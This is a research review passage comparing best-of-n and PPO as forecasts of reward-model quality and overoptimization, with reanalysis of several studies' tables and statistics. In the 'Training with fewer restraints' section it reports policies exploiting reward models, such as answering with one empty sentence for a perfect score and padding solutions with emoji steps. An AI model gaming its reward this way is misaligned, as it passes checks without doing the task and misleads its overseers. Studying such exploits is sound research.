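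Under RLOO, the gold reward stagnated in the second half of training with the ordinary reward model and kept rising with the repaired one. In a larger test with 8-billion-parameter reward models, the repaired one led to answers about 40% shorter and a slightly higher win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark (9.0% against 8.4%). The two had almost identical overall accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark of fixed pairs, although the repaired one did better on the hardest pairs. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) later compared this penalty with a method that gives training pairs different weights, but it also used fixed pairs for the comparison.

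*APLOT* reports results for both best-of-n and PPO. Its repair adds a margin μ that varies from pair to pair, so the reward model's loss becomes −log σ(r_win − r_lose − μ), where σ is the function that turns a score difference into a probability in the Bradley-Terry model. The margin is larger when the two answers are similar in meaning or the reward model barely separates them. Such pairs keep contributing to training until the preferred answer's score is far enough ahead.

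| Study | Test without policy training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Repaired model ranks fixed answers better; no best-of-n | RLOO favours the repaired model |
| *APLOT* | Gold reward rises steadily under best-of-n | PPO favours the repaired model |
| *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* | Three reward models nearly tie under best-of-n | Two of the three degrade quickly under PPO |

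The last row shows the forecast's clearest failure among these studies. Best-of-n scored the reward models nearly equally and didn't favour the wrong one, but a developer who therefore picked one at random would have had a two-in-three chance of choosing one that PPO soon exploited.

### What gets published

The agreement in these papers probably overstates how well best-of-n results predict PPO results, because researchers choose which repairs to publish. Suppose each repair has a 50% chance of working under best-of-n and, independently, a 50% chance of working under PPO. On average, a quarter of repairs would work under both. If researchers published only those, every paper would show the two methods agreeing, even though best-of-n results didn't help predict PPO results.

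Papers do report some unfavorable results. Coste and colleagues reported the weakness of the mean rule, and Eisenstein and colleagues devoted a section to the failures of ensembles. Still, when a paper's own method wins under both best-of-n and PPO, that is weak evidence that best-of-n results can forecast PPO results. Tuning can also increase the agreement between the two. For their main PPO comparison, Coste and colleagues gave each rule the KL penalty that led to its best final gold reward, but someone making a forecast before training wouldn't know which penalty that was.

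Comparisons in which the researchers have little at stake are more informative. The Google results include one, which compares three ways of combining an ensemble's scores: the mean, the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation. It covers twelve cases (two tasks, three sizes and two kinds of ensemble). In seven of them, the method with the highest gold reward under best-of-n also had the highest under PPO with the weakest penalty. Guessing would get four right on average, and the twelve cases aren't independent, so this is only slight evidence that best-of-n predicts which method will do best under PPO. The gap in gold reward between methods was never more than 0.08 under best-of-n, but reached 0.75 under PPO.

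## Fourteen mathematics reward models under best-of-n and PPO

In 2025, Kim and colleagues measured fourteen reward models released by other groups under best-of-n and trained policies against most of them with PPO. They had no reward model of their own to promote, so selective publication is less of a worry than with the tests of repairs. The reward models in the main runs of the 2022 OpenAI experiment differed only in size, but these fourteen also differ in training data and design, which makes their order harder to guess.

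### The reward models and the gold measures

Nine of the fourteen reward models give a single score to the whole answer. Two of these are released versions of the model that Yang and colleagues regularized by keeping its old output layer. The other five are process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Kim and colleagues combined the step scores with a geometric mean, so a solution with steps scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.43. Multiplying the scores would give 0.08 and would penalize long solutions just for having more steps. The geometric mean avoids that bias, but padding can raise a solution's score. Adding a fourth step scored 0.9 raises it from 0.43 to 0.52, even though the bad step is still there.

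Two policies, the mathematics model MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and the general-purpose Llama3-8B-Instruct, generated the answers, with 1,024 to each of the 500 high-school problems in MATH500. One gold measure was whether the final answer was correct. The other was the score from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen-2.5-7B, the process reward model that did best under best-of-64. This model is one of the fourteen, so its shortfall on the second measure is zero by construction.

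### What the degree of overoptimization measures

Kim and colleagues reduce each reward model's best-of-n results to one number, the degree of overoptimization:

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

Here x is the square root of the KL divergence, and f and g are the curves for the gold measure and the proxy, both fitted with the best-of-n formula from the 2022 experiment. The paper describes the upper limit k as the largest KL divergence, but on this axis it should be the square root of that, which is 2.4 at n = 1,024. Since x reaches 1.2 at n = 11, the first half of the axis covers only values of n up to 11.

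The definition is unclear about which answers each curve describes. According to the paper's appendix, each point is the gold score of the answer with the highest proxy score, averaged over the problems. That gives only one curve. The other could be the proxy score of the same answers, which would make γ a version of the proxy–gold gap. It could also be the gold score of the answers with the highest gold scores, in which case γ would compare two ways of selecting answers.

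The published values strongly suggest that γ compares two ways of selecting answers. Raw scores from different reward models have no common unit, and the appendix mentions no rescaling, yet every γ based on correctness lies between 0.35 and 1.02. For the Mistral policy, γ is also almost a straight-line function of accuracy under best-of-64, with the line accounting for 99% of the variation in γ (r² = 0.99). Extending the line gives γ = 1 at an accuracy of 26%, which is plausible for picking at random, and γ = 0 at 76%, which is plausible for a perfect selector that succeeds whenever any answer in the pool is correct.

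If g stays below f, the definition then simplifies to

$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{\int_0^k g(x)\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

γ is the share of the gain a perfect selector would get that the reward model misses. The Skywork process model has a γ of 0.416 on the Mistral policy's answers, so it captures about 58% of that gain.

A high γ therefore doesn't require any overoptimization in the usual sense, because γ mostly measures how well a reward model picks correct answers. A reward model that captured 30% of the attainable gain at every n would have a γ of 0.7, even if its accuracy never fell as n grew. Another reward model's accuracy could rise quickly, peak and collapse, and its γ could be the same.

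For the Llama policy, the version of γ that uses the Skywork model as gold adds little information. For 12 of the other 13 reward models, it equals 0.567 times the version based on correctness, to within rounding. Two separate measurements would be unlikely to have such a constant ratio, so it is safer to count them as one. For the Mistral policy, the ratio varies from model to model, as expected of separate measurements. All values of γ below are based on correctness.

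### What PPO did with the same reward models

Kim and colleagues lacked the compute to run PPO on all fourteen reward models with both policies. They trained the Mistral policy against ten, including three process reward models, which need solutions that divide cleanly into steps. The Llama policy's format was hard to control, so they trained it only against nine reward models that score whole answers. The two reward models with the lowest γ on the Llama policy's answers were both process models, so the Llama comparison leaves out the two strongest candidates.

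The table gives the results for the Mistral policy, in order of γ. Both accuracies are on MATH500.

| Reward model | γ | Accuracy with best-of-64 | Accuracy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1 (process) | 0.416 | 56.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math (process) | 0.457 | 52.8% | 30.2% |
| InternLM2 7B | 0.598 | 46.0% | 29.4% |
| GRM Llama3 8B | 0.736 | 39.6% | 28.0% |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 0.752 | 39.4% | 28.8% |
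| ArmoRM 8B | 0.782 | 37.8% | 27.2% |
| Eurus 7B | 0.801 | 35.6% | 29.2% |
| Llemma 7B (process) | 0.888 | 32.2% | 27.4% |
| Beaver 7B | 0.970 | 29.6% | 26.8% |
| Oasst Pythia 1.4B | 0.994 | 26.2% | 26.0% |

γ and PPO rank the reward models fairly similarly. Of the 45 pairs of reward models in the table, 38 are in the same order under both, 6 are in the opposite order, and one is tied under PPO. For the Llama policy, 31 of 36 pairs are in the same order. Kim and colleagues report an r² above 0.7 between γ and accuracy after PPO. The per-model values give an r² of 0.75 for the Mistral policy and 0.82 for the Llama policy.

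Plain accuracy under best-of-64 predicts PPO accuracy nearly as well as γ does. It ranks the ten reward models in the same order, and its r² with PPO accuracy is 0.72 for each policy. Fitting curves up to n = 1,024 added little to the test at n = 64.

Changing the problems weakened the relationship less than changing the optimization method did. The team also ran best-of-64 on 390 translated problems from the Chinese college entrance exam. For the Mistral policy, γ measured on MATH500 had an r² of 0.89 with accuracy on these problems. This is a fairer figure to compare with the 0.75 for PPO than the 0.99 for MATH500, which is partly circular because γ and accuracy both describe best-of-n on the same problems.

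Accuracy also varied much less after PPO. The ten policies' accuracies spanned 4.2 percentage points, while the best-of-64 results spanned 30. Ten extra points under best-of-64 were associated with only about 1.2 extra points after PPO.

### How much the correlation supports the forecast

With ten reward models, an observed r² of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9, so some relationship is very likely, but it could be weak or strong. Measurement error adds to the uncertainty, because an accuracy of 28% on 500 problems has a standard error of 2 points, about half the range of the PPO results. The policies all answered the same problems, so random variation from the choice of problems partly cancels in comparisons between them, but random variation from training does not.

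Much of the correlation comes from the extremes. For the five reward models with γ between 0.73 and 0.89, r² is only 0.12. Correlations usually shrink when the range narrows, but a developer who has already discarded the obviously weak candidates is choosing within a narrow range. The results support using best-of-n to screen out reward models like Beaver and Oasst, but give much less support for using it to choose among reward models of similar quality.

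Best-of-n can pick the wrong one of two close reward models, as it did with ArmoRM and Eurus for both policies. With the Mistral policy, ArmoRM scored 2.2 points higher than Eurus under best-of-64, but Eurus scored 2.0 points higher under PPO. With the Llama policy, Eurus scored 5.6 points higher under best-of-64, but ArmoRM scored 1.0 point higher under PPO. ArmoRM descends from Llama 3 and Eurus from Mistral 7B, so in both cases PPO worked better with the reward model that shared the policy's lineage. This fits what Malik and colleagues found, that results can drop when the lineages differ, although the PPO differences are small enough to be noise.

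A more basic limit is that the PPO tables give each policy's accuracy, but not how far its proxy reward rose or how far it moved from the base policy. They therefore can't show how much a policy exploited its reward model. A reward model that judges mathematical answers poorly would also do badly under both methods without any exploitation. The correlation is therefore evidence that best-of-n can predict a policy's final quality, but it isn't evidence that best-of-n can predict how exploitable a reward model is under RL.

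PPO training was also restrained by a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.05 for the Mistral policy and 0.08 for the Llama policy, and by its length of two passes over 30,000 problems. If a process reward model's scores lie between 0 and 1 and enter training unscaled, a half-point gain offsets the penalty for only 10 nats of divergence at a coefficient of 0.05. The same coefficient restrains the policy much less when a reward model's scores spread over ten points. The penalty may have protected some reward models more than others.

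Reinforcement learning may not have improved most of the policies. The Mistral policy scored about 28.6% on the full MATH test set before reinforcement learning, and five of the ten trained policies finished below that figure on MATH500. The comparison is rough because MATH500 is only a sample of the full set.

### Training with fewer restraints

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* reports its best PPO result with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which also had the second-lowest γ. The same reward model failed completely in *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), which used it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition. Within 100 steps the average proxy reward reached its maximum of 1.0, and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to write one sentence saying it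 would solve the problem step by step, and then stop.

This reward model checks for the first wrong step, and a sentence with no mathematics contains no wrong step. Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the reward for the whole answer. Using the geometric mean of the step scores would not have closed the loophole, because for a one-step answer it equals that step's score.

They had first tried an attack on the reward model that needed less compute, using gradients to search for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The search failed, as the best average score with 100 added tokens was 0.44, below the 0.66 that the solutions scored without any. GRPO, which could change the whole answer, still exploited a reward model that this search could not.

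The team also trained against a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork process model, a smaller relative of the one that Kim and colleagues used as their gold reward model. The score it gave the policy's answers rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the policy's accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. The policy could solve almost none of these problems before training, so accuracy had little room to fall. To test how much the score depended on style, the team reworded the trained policy's answers to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score dropped from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained policy averaged 0.25, so about 43% of the gain from training depended on style.

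These results show that a good final accuracy in one restrained run is poor evidence that a reward model would hold up under stronger optimization. They don't contradict the PPO accuracies, because the algorithm, the policy and the problems were all different.

How step scores are turned into a reward also matters. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the OpenAI team, trained another small Qwen policy on MATH problems with PPO. They added a process reward model's step scores to a reward for correct final answers. Because every extra step added to the reward, the policy learned to pad its solutions with useless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one example the rewards added up to 146. The policy ended up less accurate than one trained only on correctness.

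A reward model that scores whole solutions caused no such collapse in their experiment, but it didn't improve on the correctness reward either. Both kinds of reward model can help choose among finished answers, but a learned score may add little when the correct answer is already available in training. Kim and colleagues' geometric mean can't grow without limit as a sum can, so their PPO runs couldn't have rewarded padding this heavily.

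### The forerunner, RewardMATH

Some of the same researchers had already compared the two methods while tracking the gold reward during training. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardMATH, a benchmark with one correct and nine incorrect solutions per problem. A reward model succeeds only if it scores the correct solution above all nine incorrect ones, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. *AceMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, describes most reward models as scoring around 30% or lower on RewardMATH.

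To study overoptimization, the RewardMATH team trained proxy reward models on different amounts of data, in a set-up similar to the 2022 OpenAI experiment. They plotted gold reward and correctness against KL divergence for both best-of-n and PPO. According to *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, proxies trained on less data peaked at a lower divergence, so they overoptimized sooner.

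This outcome is closer to RL exploitability than the final accuracies reported in 2025. However, the proxies differed only in how much training data they had, so their ranking was easy to guess. For publicly released reward models, the team plotted these curves only under best-of-n. So neither study tracks the gold reward under PPO for a varied set of reward models.

### A warning about benchmarks that track γ

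Measuring γ takes over 500,000 scores per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a substitute that needed fewer. They tried 16 benchmark designs, each with a fixed set of correct and incorrect answers, and checked how closely the benchmark scores followed γ.

The design copied from RewardBench did worst. Its correct answers are human solutions averaging 219 tokens, while machine-written solutions average 407, so a reward model can separate correct from incorrect by style. Oasst Pythia scored 95% on this design but led to the worst policy under both best-of-n and PPO. Across the ten reward models trained with the Mistral policy, scores on this design have an r² below 0.01 with PPO accuracy. Designs that drew several answers from a range of language models did much better.

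Two of those designs use the same three correct and three incorrect answers to each problem but score them differently. The strict version counts a problem as a success only if every correct answer outscores every incorrect one. The pairwise version gives partial credit by averaging over the nine pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The table compares their r² values with those of the best-of-n measures.

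| Predictor | r² with γ (Mistral) | r² with PPO accuracy (Mistral) | r² with PPO accuracy (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict benchmark | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Pairwise benchmark | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy under best-of-64 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| γ itself | 1 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The strict benchmark followed γ more closely but predicted PPO results less well. Kim and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law and advise against designing benchmarks solely to match γ. They suggest that best-of-n depends on exact ranking, which the strict benchmark rewards, whereas PPO needs a stable learning signal.

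Part of this explanation is sound. Best-of-n uses only the top-ranked answer, so ranking two bad answers in the wrong order does no harm. PPO compares each answer's reward with the expected reward, so a mistaken preference between two bad answers can push the policy the wrong way. A benchmark that averages over pairs detects more of these mistakes. Kim and colleagues also tried both scoring rules with one correct answer against nine incorrect ones. The pairwise rule had the higher r² with PPO accuracy in all four combinations of answer set and policy, but only by 0.01 to 0.09.

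The evidence that one benchmark predicts better than the other is still weak. With ten reward models, a gap as large as the one between 0.74 and 0.83 would appear about a third of the time even if the two benchmarks predicted equally well. Leaving out Eurus alone changes the two values to 0.82 and 0.86.

Goodhart's law isn't needed to explain the pattern either, because nobody had optimized the 16 designs to match γ. A benchmark that matched γ perfectly would predict PPO exactly as well as γ does, with an r² of 0.75 for the Mistral policy. If another benchmark reaches 0.83, moving from it towards a perfect match with γ must eventually lower the correlation with PPO. The paper's conclusion also attributes the pattern to how the reinforcement learning algorithm and its hyperparameters affect γ. But the team measured γ with best-of-n alone, so those choices could affect only the PPO results.

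The pairwise benchmark predicted these reward models' final accuracy at least as well as the full best-of-n test did. Once the answers have been collected and checked, it needs about 3,000 scores per reward model instead of 512,000. Kim and colleagues extended the design to code and safety, but they compared those results only with best-of-16, so the benchmark has been tested as a predictor of PPO results only in mathematics.

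## Benchmark studies that compared best-of-n and PPO outcomes

Three more studies ran best-of-n and PPO with the same reward models. They mainly tested whether a reward model's score on a fixed set of answers predicts its usefulness, so they emphasize the correlation between benchmark scores and each outcome. In two of the studies, the published scores also show how well the best-of-n and PPO outcomes agree.

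### Ten reward models with different amounts of label noise

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Xueru Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then optimized a policy, also Llama 3 8B Instruct, against each reward model on 2,733 prompts from RewardBench, once with best-of-1,280 (a KL divergence of 6.2 nats) and once with PPO without a KL penalty. Each reward model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies. The ten PPO runs therefore gave 90 proxy–gold pairs, which are far from independent.

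For each pair, the team measured how much of the attainable improvement the proxy delivered:

$$\mathrm{NDR} = \frac{G(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - G(\pi_0)}{G(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - G(\pi_0)}$$

The normalised drop ratio (NDR) divides the improvement in average gold reward from optimizing against the proxy by the improvement from optimizing directly against the gold reward with the same method. Both improvements are measured relative to the base policy. A value of 1 means that the proxy worked as well as the gold reward, 0 means no improvement, and a negative value means that the policy got worse, so higher is better despite the name. The ratios were more extreme under PPO than under best-of-n.

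Wen and colleagues compared this ratio with the proxy's accuracy, the share of RewardBench pairs on which the proxy and the gold model preferred the same answer. Spearman's rank correlation between the two was 0.753 under best-of-n and 0.610 under PPO, on a scale where 1 means identical orders, 0 unrelated orders and −1 reversed orders. They had expected a lower figure for PPO because best-of-n is more localized and stable.

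Those two correlations leave the agreement between best-of-n and PPO almost undetermined. If accuracy has a correlation of a with one outcome and b with the other, the correlation between the two outcomes can be anywhere in the range

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

Here that means anywhere from −0.06 to 0.98. Both outcomes can follow accuracy fairly well and still depart from it in opposite directions.

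The gap between best-of-n (0.753) and PPO (0.610) is also fragile. A separate experiment on the KL penalty used the same ten reward models and found a correlation of only 0.484 for PPO without a penalty. The paper doesn't explain why this is lower than 0.610, and the difference is nearly as large as the gap itself. The gap also disappeared when the team measured accuracy on freshly sampled answers instead of RewardBench's own. With five answers per prompt, the correlations were 0.66 for best-of-n and 0.67 for PPO. With two, both were about 0.64, so switching to fresh answers closed the gap, and using more of them raised the correlations only slightly.

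A moderate KL penalty made PPO easier to predict. The correlation was 0.669 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.627 with a penalty of 0.10. Wen and colleagues think a small penalty makes PPO more localized and stable, and therefore more like best-of-n. Kim and colleagues used a penalty of 0.05 for the Mistral policy in their study of fourteen reward models, so their result may come from conditions in which PPO is unusually predictable.

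### Which of the reward model's mistakes matter

Wen and colleagues also investigated what a test set should contain. They ranked many answers to each prompt by gold reward and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy was most informative for best-of-n when the test compared mid-ranked answers with low-ranked ones, and for PPO when it compared high-ranked answers with mid-ranked ones. They attribute this to PPO optimizing the policy more aggressively, so that it reaches better answers and depends more on the proxy's scores for them.

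This could make best-of-n and PPO rank reward models differently. Suppose reward model A reliably rejects poor answers but can't tell good ones from excellent ones, while B has the opposite weakness. On this evidence, A would tend to look better under best-of-n and B under PPO. The result is a little puzzling, because best-of-1,280 also applies a lot of optimization pressure, and the answers it selects should also come mostly from near the top of the ranking.

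Changing which model wrote the test answers had a similar effect. Of the four models tested, Vicuna 7B, an older and weaker one, wrote the answers for which accuracy correlated most with best-of-n results (0.70) and least with PPO results (0.53). Accuracy on answers from Llama 3 8B, the policy's own model, had the lowest correlation with best-of-n (0.64) and the highest with PPO (0.65). Vicuna's answers probably include more poor ones, which would fit the finding about ranks, but the differences between the correlations are at most about twice their sampling error.

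PPO also differs from best-of-n in which category of accuracy best predicts the results on mathematics prompts. Under best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with those results, and accuracy in each of the other four categories had a correlation of at most 0.34. Under PPO, accuracy on mathematics pairs was the worst of the five predictors, with a correlation of 0.15, and accuracy on safety pairs was the best, at 0.31.

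Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompt influence each other during PPO. PPO updates one set of weights for all prompts, so rewards for answers about safety can change how the policy answers mathematics prompts. A best-of-n test on mathematics prompts can't detect this, however many answers it samples, because it picks the highest-scoring answer to each prompt separately.

Neither complication would arise if the gold reward and the proxy's error were independent and normally distributed, because a fixed share d of any gain in proxy reward would then be real. Wen and colleagues calculate the relationship between d and the accuracy A numerically, but it has a simple exact form:

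$$d = \sin^2\!\left(\pi\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

At 70% accuracy, 35% of the gain is real. This share rises to 65% at 80% accuracy and 90% at 90% accuracy. It would be the same for any method that favours answers based only on their proxy reward, so the reward models would rank in the same order under best-of-n and ideal reinforcement learning.

The experiment differed from this case even under best-of-n. When the gold model was trained on clean labels, the gold reward hardly fell for any proxy. When the gold model was trained with 15% of its labels flipped, the gold reward fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as those tested against the clean-label gold model.

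All ten reward models came from the same base model as the policy and differed only in label noise. The experiment therefore couldn't test the effect of using reward models from different base models, which mattered a great deal in the next study.

### Seventeen reward models from RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and three other areas. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with average best-of-16 performance on seven other tasks.

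Best-of-16 and PPO both started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, so they began with the same distribution of answers. The team had first tried stronger policies, but with those, a reward model's results on different tasks stopped correlating, which suggests that the differences were mostly noise.

The team ran PPO with 17 reward models, and each run took two days on 16 GPUs. The table lists the reward models in order of their best-of-16 result. "Tulu" data means 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o, "Skywork" data means 80,000 comparisons selected from existing datasets, and "both" means the two combined. The team flipped labels for three of the reward models to make them bad. The PPO column shows the average score over nine tasks, on which the starting policy averaged 54.1. Best-of-16 uses a different set of tasks, so the two columns can be compared by ranking but not by score.

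| Number | Built on | Preference data | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Llama 8B Instruct | Both | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| 14 | Llama 8B Instruct | Both | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| 15 | Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| 2 | Tulu 8B SFT | Both | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| 4 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| 7 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| 1 | Tulu 8B RL | Both | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| 5 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 52.2 | 60.1 |
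| 3 | Tulu 8B RL | Both | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| 8 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| 6 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| 16 | Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| 10 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| 17 | Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| 9 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| 11 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| 12 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 20.8 | 38.0 |

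The three reward models built on Llama Instruct ranked highest under best-of-16, but under PPO all three did worse than all nine built on Tulu models with unflipped Tulu data. The order of the three also reversed. In the largest reversal between two reward models, number 13 led number 9 by 8.4 points under best-of-16 but trailed it by 5.7 after PPO.

Some reward models built on Tulu also switch order between best-of-16 and PPO. Number 10, which was trained on flipped labels, beat number 9 by 1.8 points under best-of-16 but lost by 3.8 under PPO. Number 4 beat number 8 by 2.1 points under best-of-16 but lost by 1.2 under PPO, though a difference of 1.2 could easily be noise. Numbers 4 and 7 differ by 0.8 points under PPO, and numbers 13 and 14 differ by 1.3, even though the two models in each pair have the same base model, data, learning rate and number of training passes.

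The table below gives Spearman's rank correlation with the PPO results, for best-of-16 and for the benchmark.

| Reward models included | Best-of-16 | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| Without the three built on Llama Instruct | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Also without the two trained only on Skywork data | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Only the nine built on Tulu with unflipped Tulu data | 0.00 | −0.33 |

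Removing the three Llama-based reward models improves the forecast from nearly useless to moderately good. Best-of-16 predicts PPO better than the benchmark does in every row, but the samples are small. With 12 reward models, a correlation of 0.54 has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.85.

The zero in the last row doesn't mean much, because the nine PPO results lie within 1.2 points of each other, and runs with identical settings can differ by about that much. Malik and colleagues describe PPO performance as saturating once a reward model is reasonably good. Best-of-16 still separated the same nine reward models by up to 5.8 points. A developer could therefore see a clear winner under best-of-n where PPO would produce about equally good policies.

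An ordinary correlation, which uses scores instead of ranks, would make best-of-n look like a much better predictor of PPO outcomes. The correlation between best-of-16 and PPO is 0.85 across all 17 reward models, but 0.18 without number 12, the worst of the three with flipped labels. Best-of-n easily detects a reward model that bad, but almost any other test would too.

A developer who picked the reward model with the highest best-of-16 score would choose number 13, and PPO training with it would produce a policy 0.4 points better than the starting one. If the developer considered only reward models built on Tulu, the choice would be number 2, whose policy had the second-highest PPO score of all 17.

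### Why a reward model's lineage might matter

Some of the 17 reward models differ only in their starting model. Model 15 used the same training data, learning rate and number of epochs as models 4 and 7, but started from Llama Instruct instead of Tulu SFT. Its best-of-16 result was 1.1 to 1.7 points higher than theirs, and its PPO result was 3.1 to 3.9 points lower. Models 13 and 14 differ from model 2 in the same way, and their PPO results were 4.6 to 5.9 points lower than model 2's.

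The two starting models, Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, were both trained from Llama 3.1 8B Base but differ in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. But the reward model doesn't have to start from exactly the same version as the policy. Reward models 1 and 3 started from Tulu 8B RL, a later stage of the Tulu model, and worked about as well as the others.

Malik and colleagues establish the effect but not its cause. Poor judgement of the policy's initial answers can't explain it, because the best-of-16 answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT itself, and the Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among them. The problem therefore arises only when the policy starts to change.

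A long rise followed by a collapse doesn't explain the results well either. The team reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, so a policy that improved a lot and then got worse would still have scored well. The best checkpoints with Llama-based reward models were only 0.4 to 2.3 points above the starting policy. Either the policies learned little of value from the start, or training harmed them before they reached a good checkpoint.

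Reward models may also inherit preferences from the model they started from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences between the values favoured by reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma. It traces these differences to the probabilities that the underlying models assign to words, and ultimately to pretraining. Here, Tulu and Llama Instruct share the same pretraining, so any such difference would have to come from post-training. That is plausible, because Malik and colleagues found that abilities gained in post-training seem to carry over to reward models. A reward model built on Llama Instruct might pull a Tulu policy towards Llama Instruct's habits, which may not help on the nine tasks.

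The scale of the scores could matter too, since the same KL coefficient restrains a policy more when the reward model's scores are close together. The team repeated the runs for the mismatched reward models with a coefficient of 0.0325 instead of 0.05, and the gap remained. This change affects the trade-off between reward and the KL penalty as much as multiplying the scores by about 1.5 would, so the check doesn't rule out larger differences in scale. The lineage comparison also can't rule out reward variance, the spread of a reward model's scores over the policy's answers to one prompt, as an alternative explanation.

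Kim and colleagues' results with ArmoRM and Eurus also favoured the reward model from the policy's own lineage, but the differences were small enough to be noise. The seventeen runs are better evidence because the changes in PPO score are several times larger than the differences between reward models with identical settings.

### Training on unfamiliar prompts

Malik and colleagues report a second kind of mismatch. Reward models 16 and 17 were trained only on Skywork data, so they had not been trained on the kind of prompts that PPO used. After PPO, their policies scored 57.0 and 58.5, lower than the policies from all nine reward models built on Tulu with unflipped Tulu data. Yet both reward models scored higher on RewardBench 2 than seven of those nine.

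The best-of-16 ranking did provide a warning about the two Skywork reward models, placing them below eight of the other nine. Number 17 has the same base model, learning rate and number of passes as numbers 4 and 7. It scored 3.8 to 4.4 points lower than they did under best-of-16 and 1.0 to 1.8 points lower under PPO. Leaving out the two Skywork reward models therefore lowers the rank correlation from 0.63 to 0.54.

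Unfamiliar prompts may not be the only reason, because the reward models trained on Skywork data may have been worse at recognizing true answers, which would hurt results with either best-of-n or PPO. On the factual questions in RewardBench 2, the best reward model built on Tulu SFT and trained on Skywork data had an accuracy of 62.9%, compared with 74.3% for the best one trained on Tulu data. Of the areas the benchmark covers, factual accuracy also correlated most strongly with best-of-16 results. Training reward models on equally informative data, with and without PPO's prompts, would separate the two explanations.

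### What the seventeen runs left out

The PPO experiment measured how good the policies became, but it did not report the final proxy reward or the proxy–gold gap, so its results don't show how exploitable the reward models were. Two reward models with final scores of 60 could differ greatly in how much their proxy rewards had risen without a matching improvement in the policy.

The KL penalty and the choice of the best checkpoint also made overoptimization harder to see. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a best checkpoint can conceal. It compared two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, that write out their reasoning before choosing between answers. Their scores differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. The team then used each model to train a Qwen3-8B policy with reinforcement learning.

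The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tasks. Comparing only the best checkpoints would have missed most of this difference.

Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to correct verdicts reached for unsound reasons, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it uses bullet points. A policy can learn to supply bullet points without becoming more sympathetic. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, a stronger model judged the reasons unsound for 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Qwen3-14B is also from the same model series as the policy, which may have contributed. The comparison didn't include best-of-n, so it is unclear whether that test, which takes less compute, would have revealed the problem.

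The same-tokenizer restriction on PPO excluded reward models built on Qwen or Gemma, so the lineage effect among the seventeen reward models comes from a fairly small mismatch. The effect might be larger for more distantly related models, but the last of the three studies gives a reason not to assume so.

### Six reward models from other lineages

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tests whether reward models can recognize answers that suit a particular person. Each question comes with a list of what the person who asked it wanted to learn. A larger language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, uses this list to grade the answers, and its grades serve as the gold reward. The reward models are given only the question and the answer.

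The team used six publicly available reward models for best-of-16 and for PPO without a KL penalty. The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, while the reward models are based on Llama or InternLM2, so none came from the same model family as the policy. The starting policy had an average gold reward of 0.136.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.2261 | 0.3332 |
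| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.2193 | 0.3287 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.1904 | 0.1653 |
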